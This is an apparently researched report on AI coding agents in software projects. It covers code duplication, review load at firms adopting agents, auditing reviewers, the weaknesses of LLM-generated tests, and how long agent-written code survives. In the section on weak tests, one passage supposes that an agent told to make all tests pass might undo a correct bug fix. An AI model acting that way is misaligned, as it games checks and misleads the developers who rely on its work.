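They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. A model turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does, so that similar functions get similar vectors. The researchers compared every new function with every existing one and gave each pull request the score of its closest match:

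redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

The average score was 0.287 for agents, nearly twice the 0.153 for people. Part of this difference could come from the formula, which counts only the closest match. A pull request that adds more functions therefore has more chances of a high score, even if its author is no more prone to duplication.

Huang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the emotions in human review comments on 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. Comments on agent-written code were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on human-written code more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

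That conclusion goes further than the data. A reviewer can ask politely for a complete rewrite, and people may see little point in getting angry at an agent. The study also did not check whether reviewers had pointed out the duplicates.

Farrag comes closer to measuring this. He checked 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 projects and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function the author could have used. The true share is probably higher, because his method misses many references. The odds that a comment named such code were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in code files, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%, although the pattern is unclear among the largest projects.

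Farrag found a similar pattern for human pull requests in 1,845 of the same projects, and no robust difference between agents and people. So reviewers sometimes look beyond the changed lines, and they seem to do so about as often for agents as for people. If agents duplicate code nearly twice as often as people, as they did in crewAI, reviewing both with equal care would let more of the agents' duplicates through.

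#### Strictness towards AI

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower than the human one, and only 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. These are survey answers, and a reviewer with 20 pull requests waiting may behave differently.

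Strict reviewers can also misjudge code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning careless AI output. The maintainers had closed most of these without comment or review, and some only because the code looked AI-generated. Rejecting code on sight will keep out some flawed changes, but also some sound ones.

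Performance fixes offer a more direct check, because running the code shows whether it got faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower.

### What happened to review when firms adopted agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies review inside companies. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells companies software for tracking their engineers' work. The August version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million events, such as commits and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026.

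Because the firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton can compare firms that have adopted them with firms that have not yet done so, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and writes 40% more code by June, while a firm that has not yet adopted them writes 10% more over the same months. Chen and Stratton would attribute the 30-point difference to agents. They combine many such comparisons.

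This works only if both firms would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long legal and security approval takes, which should have little to do with the firm's growth. But a firm that adopts agents quickly may also be reorganising in other ways.

After adopting agents, firms wrote 30% more lines of code, with 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in finished work, measured by the number of tasks and larger projects that firms marked as resolved. Their estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks could have become bigger, which would hide an increase, so the researchers predicted how long each would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

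Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. The table compares the two versions. The August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, and the November column comes from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| After adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
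|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time in review (August) or until approval (November) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Pull requests with changes requested | From 13% to about 25% | n/a |

The claim that agents produce more code but no more finished work is already out of date. The new estimate is 13.7%, above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Newer agents may explain the difference, though the sample of firms also changed. Finished work still grew much less than code did. In separate data, Demirer and colleagues also found that gains in coding shrank before they reached releases, because the remaining human work limited them.

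### Whether review is catching flaws or overloaded

Woodruff reads these results as good news because reviewers are catching the extra flaws. For every 100 pull requests a firm had before adopting agents, reviewers requested changes to 13 and passed 87 without requesting any. After adoption, the firm has 123 pull requests and reviewers send back about 31, which leaves 92. So about 18 of the 23 extra pull requests go back to the author at least once.

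Other November figures support this reading. Reviewers were already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4% and coding labour fell by 22.7%. Dividing the growth in review labour by the growth in code suggests that reviewers spent about 6% more labour on each pull request and about the same on each line. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

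The bug reports are the weakest part of this argument. They leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff also acknowledges that firms that pay to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than others.

Reviewers may instead be overloaded. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, as would be expected if work arrived faster than people could review it. Reviews also took 58.5% longer, but that does not necessarily mean reviewers spent more time reading the code, since a reviewer may leave a pull request open for a day and look at it for five minutes.

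The extra comments are also ambiguous, because AI may have written many of them. Pipeline Mag reports that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise in comments per pull request includes these, and AI wrote none before, comments by people rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04).

Firms may also have raised their standards. One engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said that after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required senior staff to approve it. Such a rule would lengthen reviews and increase requests for changes even if the code were no worse than before.

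Both main readings can be true, because an overloaded reviewer can still find many flaws. The quality of the code reaching production depends on how many they miss, which the number of pull requests they send back does not show. Suppose all 31 that they sent back were flawed. If 40 of the 123 were flawed in total, 9 flawed ones got through, whereas if 60 were flawed, 29 got through. The firm's review statistics would be the same in both cases.

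Firms also have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review improves at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff warns that a shorter approval time looks the same on a dashboard whether reviewers understand changes faster or have stopped reading them.

### How to audit a reviewer

A company can find out how many flaws its reviewers miss by giving them changes whose quality it already knows. This yields two error rates:

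false rejection rate = sound changes sent back ÷ sound changes reviewed

miss rate = flawed changes approved ÷ flawed changes reviewed

False rejections make the author revise or defend code that was fine, and misses put flawed code into the product. METR's control puts the false rejection rate at 32%, if all 47 human patches were sound. METR did not set out to measure how often reviewers miss faults. Its closest evidence is a check on 31 patches that had failed the tests, in which maintainers approved a patch for only one of 27 problems. METR treats that case as an error in the tests, but the maintainer could also have missed a fault.

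Together, the two rates show how much an approval is worth:

odds that approved code is flawed = odds before review × miss rate ÷ (1 − false rejection rate)

The table applies this to four invented reviewers, who each receive 100 changes of which 30 are flawed.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Approved | Flawed, of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 10% | 69 | 6 (9%) |
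| Harsh | 20% | 30% | 55 | 6 (11%) |
| Hurried | 50% | 10% | 78 | 15 (19%) |
| Random | 70% | 30% | 70 | 21 (30%) |

The careful and random reviewers approve almost the same number of changes, but the random reviewer lets through more than three times as many flawed ones. The harsh reviewer rejects more code than the careful one but blocks no more flaws.

An audit could work as follows.

1. Collect sound changes. Choose ones that the project merged at least several months ago and that have needed no fixes since. Leave out any that the reviewer wrote or reviewed, because they may recognise them.
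2. Collect flawed changes. Some should be real ones that the project merged and later had to fix, restored to their original form. These are hard cases, since they got past a reviewer once. Add others by planting faults in sound changes, including security holes and duplicated functions as well as ordinary bugs.
3. Confirm every fault, ideally with a test that fails because of it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, studied how AI reviewers handle patches that look plausible but are wrong. Language-model agents labelled the 90 patches, and the three authors each checked 30 of them.
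4. Remove the names and dates, and mix the two kinds. Use a private copy of the project so that no planted fault can reach production. Tell reviewers that an audit will take place, but not which changes belong to it.
5. Ask for a decision and a reason. If a reviewer sends back a change with a security hole because of a badly named variable, count the hole as missed.
6. Calculate both rates separately for human and AI reviewers, and for each kind of fault. A reviewer may catch nearly every bug and hardly any duplication.

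Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of around 15%. People also tend to read more carefully when they know they are being checked, so the miss rate in everyday work is probably higher than the audit shows.

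## Judging generated tests

Much of the code that agents submit consists of tests, which made up almost two thirds of the lines that Copilot's agent added to dotnet/runtime. Companies also run tools that write only tests, and engineers accept a far larger share of their output than of ordinary code suggestions. But a test that checks nothing also passes, so a test isn't necessarily good because it passes or because an engineer accepts it.

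### What a test checks

A unit test runs a small piece of a program, such as one function, and checks what it does. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides a test into two parts. The prefix sets up the inputs and calls the function, and the oracle defines the expected result. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might call it with 3 and 7. The oracle would be an assertion, a line that makes the test fail unless the answer is 7.

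The oracle is often the harder part, because whoever writes it has to know what the program should do, and many projects have no written record of that. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more and charges $5 on smaller ones. A developer writes this function:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
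```

The comparison should be `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly $50 wrongly pays $5. A model given only this code may treat $5 as the intended fee at $50 and generate a test that expects it. The test passes now but will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments on single functions in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote the tests from faulty code. In most of these failures, the tests probably missed the bug rather than treating it as correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that most tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed version, because they never checked the behaviour that was wrong.

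Models write better tests when they have a description of what the code should do. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote oracles from a requirement without seeing the code, and those oracles agreed more with the requirement than with the code. The study covered only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement after seeing the fix, so the requirements may have been clearer than real ones. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that written specifications improved fault detection, but people still had to check the expected results.

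### Four filters

A team can discard many bad tests automatically before anyone reviews them.

| Filter | What it removes | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The test compiles | Calls to functions that don't exist | Any test that can run |
| It passes several times in a row | Tests with random results, and expectations the code doesn't meet | Tests that treat a bug as correct |
| It adds coverage | Tests that run only lines other tests already run | Tests that run new lines without checking the result |
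| It fails when someone plants a fault | Tests that don't notice the fault | Tests that treat a bug as correct |

Coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. The last filter is mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small harmful change to the code, called a mutant, and runs the tests again. If no test fails, the tests are not checking the behaviour that the mutant changed.

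Here are four possible tests of the delivery function. The planted fault makes large orders pay $5 as well.

| Test | On the current code | With the planted fault | The real bug at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the fee for $80 is a number | Passes | Still passes | Missed |
| B: the fee for $80 is $0 | Passes | Fails, as it should | Missed |
| C: the fee for $50 is $5 | Passes | Still passes | Treated as correct |
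| D: the fee for $50 is $0 | Fails | n/a | Found |

If the function had no tests before, test A raises its coverage from zero to two of the three lines in its body. It compiles and passes every time but catches nothing, because $0 and $5 are both numbers. Test B is much more useful, but it runs exactly the same lines, so a coverage report shows the same result for both.

Mutation testing distinguishes test A from test B, but it doesn't solve the oracle problem. A tool might fix the bug by changing `>` to `>=` and count that change as a planted fault. Test C would then fail on the corrected code and be credited with catching a fault. Test D, the only one that finds the real bug, never reaches this stage because it fails on the current code.

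### Meta's first test generator

*Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool Meta used in late 2023 to extend tests that people had written. The tool applied the first three filters and required each new test to pass five times in a row. It discarded failing tests because it could not distinguish failures caused by bugs in the code from those caused by wrong expectations in the tests, which were more likely.

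The researchers tried it on 86 test classes, which are files of related tests, from two Instagram products.

| At least one new test that | Share of the 86 classes |
|---|---|
| Compiled | 75% |
| Compiled and passed every time | 57% |
| Compiled, passed every time and added coverage | 25% |

These figures are shares of classes, not of test cases as stated in the paper's summary, and the model could make many attempts per class. In later use at Instagram and Facebook, only 1,321 of 32,531 attempts (4%) passed all three filters.

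Meta reports that engineers accepted 73% of the tool's proposals. The table breaks this down by event, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

| Event in 2023 | Submitted | Accepted | Accepted, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| Instagram, December | 42 | 36 | 90% |
| Facebook, December | 280 | 144 | 69% |
| All three | 339 | 196 | 74% |

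The 73% therefore seems to leave out proposals that nobody reviewed or that the team withdrew. Engineers accepted 58% of everything submitted. The Facebook figures are the best guide to ordinary use, because engineers there received the tests without any preparation, whereas at Instagram in December two of the researchers looked at the proposals first.

The only test that engineers turned down in November was a real version of test A. It ran a half-finished function and contained a note to add an assertion, but it passed the filters because it raised coverage. The accepted tests often added little coverage. The median test in that event covered 2.5 new lines, though one happened to cover 1,326.

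### Planting faults first

Mutation testing is more than 50 years old, but few companies could use it on large systems. According to Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025), older tools used fixed rules to plant huge numbers of faults. Many of the faults were unrealistic, and running the tests against all of them took a lot of computing power.

Meta's next system, ACH, uses a language model to plant a few realistic faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its application to privacy. The model reads about a past privacy bug and adds a similar one to another part of the code. If the existing tests still pass, they have missed the fault. ACH then prompts the model to check whether the change alters what the program does. If it does, the model writes a test that must pass on the original code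 and fail on the faulty version.

From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 4,660 uncaught faults that it classified as real and 571 tests that each caught one of them. Of these tests, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM's last filter would have discarded them. TestGen-LLM's own tests caught an estimated 2.4% of the planted faults, compared with 15% for ACH. The comparison favours ACH, which wrote its tests for those faults, but it also shows that aiming for coverage gave little protection against them.

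In a first trial, engineers accepted 27 of 30 tests, four of them after simple changes. In December 2024 they accepted 140 of 191 (73%). Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 and WhatsApp's 50 of 91, although the WhatsApp group rated its tests at least as relevant to privacy as the Messenger group did. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams' different cultures explain the gap.

Engineers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, although the exercise was meant to produce privacy tests. They accepted many of the others because they covered a substantial amount of code or an awkward special case. The 73% acceptance rate therefore measures how often engineers found a test worth having, not how often a test guarded against privacy bugs.

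### Keeping the tests that fail

Meta has since tried to use failing tests too. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on a proposed change. If the delivery function had correctly used `>=` and a new change replaced it with `>`, test D would be such a test. The failure proves that the behaviour changed, but not that the change was a mistake.

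The team asked the engineer who made each change to judge whether the new behaviour was intended. Over about six weeks in 2025, it sent short messages to 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes.

Only 20% of these reports led to anything, compared with 73% for Meta's other two systems, but the acceptance rate is a poor way to compare tools that do such different jobs. The other two had to discard any test that exposed an existing bug, whereas this one stopped four serious failures and caused 33 short interruptions.

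### Newer deployments

*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)*, by You, Dong and colleagues (2026), reports a higher rate. Their tool, built with ByteDance, generated 3,196 tests in nine months from March 2025, and engineers adopted 2,730 of them (85.4%).

Unlike unit tests, each of these tests replays a series of requests between services, such as those sent when a user saves a hashtag to their favourites and then opens the list. An engineer describes the scenario in words and supplies a recording of the network traffic. The model selects the relevant requests and what to check, and ordinary software confirms that the fields to be checked exist in the recorded responses. The expected result comes from the engineer's description, so these tests are less likely to treat a bug as correct.

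Engineers may have edited some of the tests they adopted. In a separate evaluation on 51 scenarios, 42 of the tool's drafts matched the intended test exactly, and another 8 were usable after minor edits.

Open-source maintainers have been just as receptive. For *Boosting Rust Unit Test Coverage through Hybrid Program Analysis* (2025), Chu, Feng and colleagues submitted 91 generated tests to eight projects written in Rust. Maintainers merged 80 (88%), rejected 5 and had not yet decided on 6. All the tests covered previously untested code, which makes them easy to accept. The researchers had run their tool on 3,219 functions, so the 91 tests are a small part of what it could have produced.

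### Why engineers accept so many generated tests

Developers accept about 30% of autocomplete suggestions. Foster and colleagues expected a higher rate for ACH because autocomplete offers fragments that may not compile, while ACH proposes complete tests that have been shown to run and catch something. Engineers also receive these tests on request rather than while typing.

Much of the difference comes from where the counting starts. TestGen-LLM discarded 96% of its attempts before anyone saw them. If engineers accept 73% of the remaining 4%, they accept about 3% of what the model wrote. Filtering raises the acceptance rate for tests, as hiding unpromising suggestions does for autocomplete, but the test filters run the code rather than only predicting whether a person will like it.

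But filtering can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's repair agent also tested its fixes before proposing them, and engineers merged fewer than a third of those they reviewed. A new test is safer to accept than a fix because it doesn't change the product or the existing tests, and if it is useless, nobody will notice for a while. Engineers therefore accept tests more readily, which makes acceptance weaker evidence of quality.

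### Tests that agents write during other work

Most generated tests don't go through Meta's filters. An agent adds them while building a feature or fixing a bug and submits them in the same pull request. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects set up for agents, and found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed tests, compared with 13% of other commits.

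Agents also used more mocking, which replaces something the code depends on with a stand-in. For example, a test of a checkout page might use a fake payment service that always returns "paid". This makes the test fast and repeatable, and no real money moves. But if a change in the real service's response breaks the checkout, the test will still pass.

Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the 36% as a share of all agent commits. Based on how many commits touched tests, the share is about 8% of all agent commits, compared with about 3% of other commits.

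This difference doesn't establish that agents mock too much. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by searching names in test code for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", which can't show whether a mock was necessary. Agents may also have worked on code with more outside dependencies. On the other hand, unsigned agent commits probably make the difference look smaller than it is.

### What generated tests leave unchecked

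In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined what generated tests check. They had four models write tests for 895 complicated Java functions, prompting each model in four ways. This produced 14,320 tests, of which 10,329 (72.1%) were fit for further analysis.

Of the remaining 3,991 tests, 1,437 did not compile and 1,384 failed when run. Another 1,073 were placeholders that asserted only that true is true, and 97 could not be classified. One small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, accounted for well over half of these failures. Of the tests from the other models, 85% were usable.

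In 623 of the tests that failed when run, the expected result didn't match what the code returned. The researchers treated the existing code as correct, so a test that had found a real bug would also count as a failure.

The usable tests concentrated on ordinary inputs.

| Situation | Share of cases tested |
|---|---|
| A true-or-false input set to true, or to false | Over 93% |
| An empty text or list | 38.8% |
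| A missing value (null) | 34.8% |
| A negative number | 23.8% |
| The fallback when no listed option applies | 31.2% |
| Code that handles an error | 10.0% |

For the first four rows, the researchers checked whether a test used such an input. For the last two, they disabled the relevant code and checked whether a test failed. Nine times out of ten, no test failed when they removed the error handling.

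Some of these gaps matter less than they appear to, because a function may never receive a negative number in practice. The true shares for inputs may also be higher, since the value of 29% of the inputs could not be determined. The study did not compare the generated tests with human-written tests of the same functions, and earlier research found that people favour ordinary inputs too. When the prompt made GPT-5.4 first plan which cases to test, its coverage of missing values rose from 33% to 66%.

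The tests' assertions were better than their choice of inputs. When the researchers changed a returned value that a test had reached, the test detected the change 84% of the time. The assertions were weakest for structured results, such as a customer record. When such a result was returned with some of its contents wrong, tests detected the error in only 53 of 163 cases.

*VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with three agents on 15 student projects. The tests usually ran, and weak assertions and missing special cases were more common than errors that stopped the tests from running. The evidence is weaker because the agents graded one another's tests.

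### How weak tests let later faults through

A weak test does little harm until somebody changes the code it was supposed to protect. If a developer accidentally makes every customer pay for delivery, test A still passes and the automated checks show no problem.

Test A can also keep a better test out of the suite. Test A already covers the lines for large orders, so a coverage filter will discard test B for adding no coverage. People who look for untested code in a coverage report will skip those lines too.

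When someone corrects the fee at $50, Test C fails, which makes the correction look like a mistake. A developer in a hurry, or an agent told to make all the tests pass, may then undo the correction.

The effect on what gets merged depends on both the tests and the reviewers:

faulty changes merged = faulty changes written × share the tests miss × share reviewers miss

Suppose developers and agents write 100 faulty changes over a year, and reviewers miss half of those that reach them. If the tests catch 60, then 20 of the remaining 40 are merged. Weaker tests with the same coverage might catch only 30, and 35 of the remaining 70 would then be merged. This assumes reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but a reviewer who sees high coverage and passing tests may well look less closely.

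A team that accepts many generated tests can measure how well they detect faults by planting realistic faults in its own code and counting how many the tests catch. It should take the tests' expected results from the requirements, because planting faults in code that is already wrong can't reveal a test that expects the wrong result.

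## Following merged code to see how long it lasts

A common worry is that projects merge AI code quickly and then soon rewrite it or throw it away. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) call this the disposable code hypothesis in *Will It Survive?* and trace it to reports by GitClear, a company that sells analytics on developers' work.

### GitClear's churn reports

GitClear measures churn as the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them. Its first report covered about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. According to DevClass, about two thirds came from companies that had agreed to share data and the rest from open-source projects, mostly those of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. GitClear left out blank lines and repeated copies of the same commit. It found that churn was rising as AI assistants spread, and projected that churn would double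 from its 2021 level by 2024.

GitClear's later reports focus more on copied code. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million changed lines and reports that developers now copy and paste more lines than they move. The latest analysis, from June 2026, covers 623 million code changes since 2023. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose by 81% from its pre-AI level, while the movement of existing code to new places, a sign of reuse, fell by 70%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, said that churn had risen "only somewhat". The newest GitClear data are therefore much better evidence of a decline in tidying and reusing code than of developers throwing AI code away.

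These trends also don't separate AI code from human code. As Robbes and colleagues point out, GitClear's early reports compared the periods before and after Copilot because GitClear had no better signal of who wrote what. Suppose overall churn rises from 4% to 5% while AI goes from writing nothing to writing a quarter of the lines. That could happen because AI lines have a churn of 8% while human lines stay at 4%, or because companies are in more of a hurry and churn rises to 5% for both.

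GitClear has since compared developers by how much they use AI, reporting in January 2026 that heavy users produced 9 times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. The ninefold figure measures the amount of churn rather than its share of the code. If a non-user writes 100 durable lines and 5 that churn, the heavy user writes 400 to 1,000 durable lines and 45 that churn. Churn is then about 5% of the non-user's lines and 4% to 10% of the heavy user's. The two groups also differ in other ways. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* notes that early adopters are often senior engineers or work at fast-moving startups.

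### From single lines to a survival curve

To test the disposable code hypothesis, researchers have to follow individual lines of code whose origin is known. They use survival analysis, a method borrowed from medicine, where it measures how long patients live after a treatment.

1. List every line that a merged pull request added. The day of the merge is day 0.
2. Follow each line through the project's later commits. Git, the software that stores the history, can report the last commit in which a line still existed, so the next commit is the one that changed or deleted it.
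3. Record how many days the line lasted. If it is still unmodified when the data end, record how long it has lasted so far. Statisticians call such a line censored.
4. Draw a curve of the share of lines still unmodified after each number of days.

The censored lines make the last step harder than it sounds. In this invented example, a project merges ten lines at different times.

| Lines | What happened to them |
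|---|---|
| 2 | Changed on day 10 |
| 3 | Still unmodified on day 30, when the data end |
| 1 | Changed on day 50 |
| 4 | Still unmodified on day 150, when the data end |

Three of the ten lines changed, so one might say that 70% survive for 150 days. But that assumes the three newest lines will last that long, when nobody has seen them past day 30. Leaving them out gives 4 of 7, or 57%, which is too pessimistic because it ignores that they did last 30 days. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each line for as long as it was observed. Each time lines change, it multiplies the curve by

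1 − (lines that changed ÷ unmodified lines under observation just before)

On day 10, two of ten lines change, which leaves 80% unchanged. By day 50, only five lines are still under observation, and one of them changes. The estimated survival is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 64%.

To compare two groups, researchers use the hazard ratio (HR), which says how likely agent lines are to change at any moment compared with human lines. If 1 in 1,000 unmodified human lines changes on a given day, an HR of 0.8 means that 0.8 in 1,000 agent lines do, and an HR of 1.5 means 1.5 in 1,000. When the ratio stays constant over time,

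share of agent lines surviving = (share of human lines surviving)^HR

If 70% of human lines survive a year, an HR of 0.8 gives 75% for agent lines, and an HR of 1.5 gives 59%.

As with merge rates, it is best to compare agent-written lines only with human-written lines from the same project, because projects differ greatly in how often they rewrite code.

### Results from 215 projects

Rahman and colleagues applied this method to 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset. They followed each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025. They classed Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as human-supervised, because a developer starts each task and reviews the result, and Devin as an autonomous agent. AIDev does not record how closely anyone supervised the work.

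| Code from | Modified within 14 days | Modified by the end of 2025 | HR against human code (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents | 8.3% | 24.1% | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |
| All agents | n/a | 28.0% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% | 1 |

At any moment, a line written by an agent was about 17% less likely to change than a human-written line in the same project. Devin's hazard ratio is slightly below 1 even though a larger share of its lines changed than of human lines, because the percentages compare code from different projects, while the hazard ratio compares code within the same project.

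The table gives every pull request the same weight, however many lines it added. The researchers explain why with an example of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. In that case 91% of the lines have changed, even though they all came from 1% of the pull requests. In the real data, giving every line the same weight moved the HR for all agents to 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20 that includes 1, meaning no difference.

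The agents' advantage also took time to appear. The HR was 1.01 in the first 14 days, the period that GitClear's churn covers, and 0.65 after 90 days. Some of this advantage may come from timing, because projects merged most of the supervised agents' code about two months later than the human code. When the researchers compared only code merged in the same project and month, the HR for supervised agents was 0.96, but this estimate is imprecise because few projects had both kinds of code in the same month. The study is good evidence against the disposable code hypothesis for these agents, but much weaker evidence that their code outlasts human code.

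### The study that found human code lasts longer

Popescu and colleagues reached a different result in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026). According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu's team took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether the lines it added were still unchanged up to three days, one week and three weeks later. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of the five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules and Devin), though the differences were small.

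Measuring survival by whole commits puts large commits at a disadvantage. If every line has a 1% chance of changing, a commit of 11 lines stays intact 90% of the time and one of 31 lines 73% of the time. In the GitHub data from February 2026, the median human commit had 11 lines and the median AI-assisted commit had 31, so agents could do worse on this measure even if their lines lasted just as long.

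Whether human or AI-generated code appears to last longer also depends on how long it is followed. In Rahman and colleagues' data, 90.4% of human lines were still unmodified after 30 days, compared with 88.8% for supervised agents and 88.2% for Devin. The order reversed after about 45 to 60 days, and human code was still behind at the end of the year.

In a new analysis of their own data, published in November 2026, Rahman and colleagues also copied the design of Popescu and colleagues, but counted lines instead of whole commits. After three weeks, 91.7% of human-written lines were unchanged. The share was lower for Claude Code (81.8%) and Devin (88.6%), as Popescu and colleagues had found, but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). When they compared code only within the same project, the only clear difference was that Copilot's code lasted longer.

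### One body of code, 88 analyses

In the November paper, Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much such results depend on the method. They identified nine choices that researchers have to make in every study of this kind.

| Choice | What it changed in their data |
|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Only 36% of the changes found by line number were real, against 99% when following the line itself |
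| Which files to keep | 46.5% of human lines changed with third-party and generated files included, 25.0% without |
| What to count | Devin's HR was 0.90 by line, 1.19 by pull request and 1.56 by block of adjacent lines |
| What counts as a change | 18.8% of edits to a line's content altered only spaces |
| How to find the reason for a change | Keyword rules matched human judgement much less often than language models did |
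| Whether to compare across or within projects | Supervised agents' HR was 0.89 across projects and 0.81 within them |
| How to calculate uncertainty | Devin's code seemed to change sooner in 15 of 22 analyses, or in only 3 |
| How long to follow the code | Keeping only code with eight months of data moved Devin's HR from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| How to identify who made a change | People made 87.7% of changes, or 83.7% if commits naming an agent as co-author count as the agent's |

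They ran 44 analyses for supervised agents and 44 for Devin, combining different ways of following, selecting, counting, defining and comparing lines. They varied the other four choices separately. The next table uses their preferred way of calculating uncertainty.

| Code from | Compared | Lasts longer than human code | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | Across projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
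| Supervised agents | Within projects | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin | Across projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin | Within projects | 0 | 22 | 0 |

#### Supervised agents

Code from supervised agents lasted at least as long as human code in all but one analysis, which tracked lines by line number, a method the researchers had found unreliable. To test whether chance could explain the 13 and 11 results in the agents' favour, they shuffled the labels showing who wrote each pull request and repeated all the analyses 500 times. The shuffled labels rarely produced as many results in the agents' favour.

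This result mostly reflects Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects. The estimates for the other agents are too uncertain to show a difference. Claude Code's hazard ratio, which is based on only 31 pull requests, was 1.66 in the first study, which counted pull requests equally, and 0.93 in the second, which counted lines equally. All of this code dates from before August 2025, so the study doesn't show how long code from current agents lasts.

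#### Devin

Devin's result depends on the method, partly because of a single pull request to the project pdfme. It added 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and only 4.8% of those added lines later changed. When counted by line, Devin's HR was 0.90 with this pull request and 1.42 without it. The pull request also explains much of the effect of the observation period, because it was too recent to have eight months of data.

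The other reason is how researchers calculate uncertainty. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. If the calculation treats lines as independent, one person's decision counts as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last. Devin's HR of 0.90 then has an interval of 0.88–0.91, which looks like clear proof that its code lasts longer than human code. Allowing for lines in the same project to change together widens the interval to 0.43–1.89, which is compatible with Devin's code changing half as often as human code or nearly twice as often.

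The 22 analyses that found no difference within projects don't prove that Devin's code lasts as long as human code either. Only 31 projects contained both kinds, so the comparison could detect a difference only if one kind changed about three times as often as the other.

### Who changes agent code

People made 1,816 of the 2,070 commits that modified agent code, or 87.7%, so developers do most of the work when agent code doesn't last. Their share was 88.6% for supervised agents' code and 85.7% for Devin's, compared with 96.9% for human code.

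When an agent changed agent-written code, the code was almost always its own. Devin made its changes a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and Copilot a median of 42 days after. The researchers read 20 of Devin's changes and found that 14 continued the work of the original pull request, so some early changes to Devin's code were not repairs.

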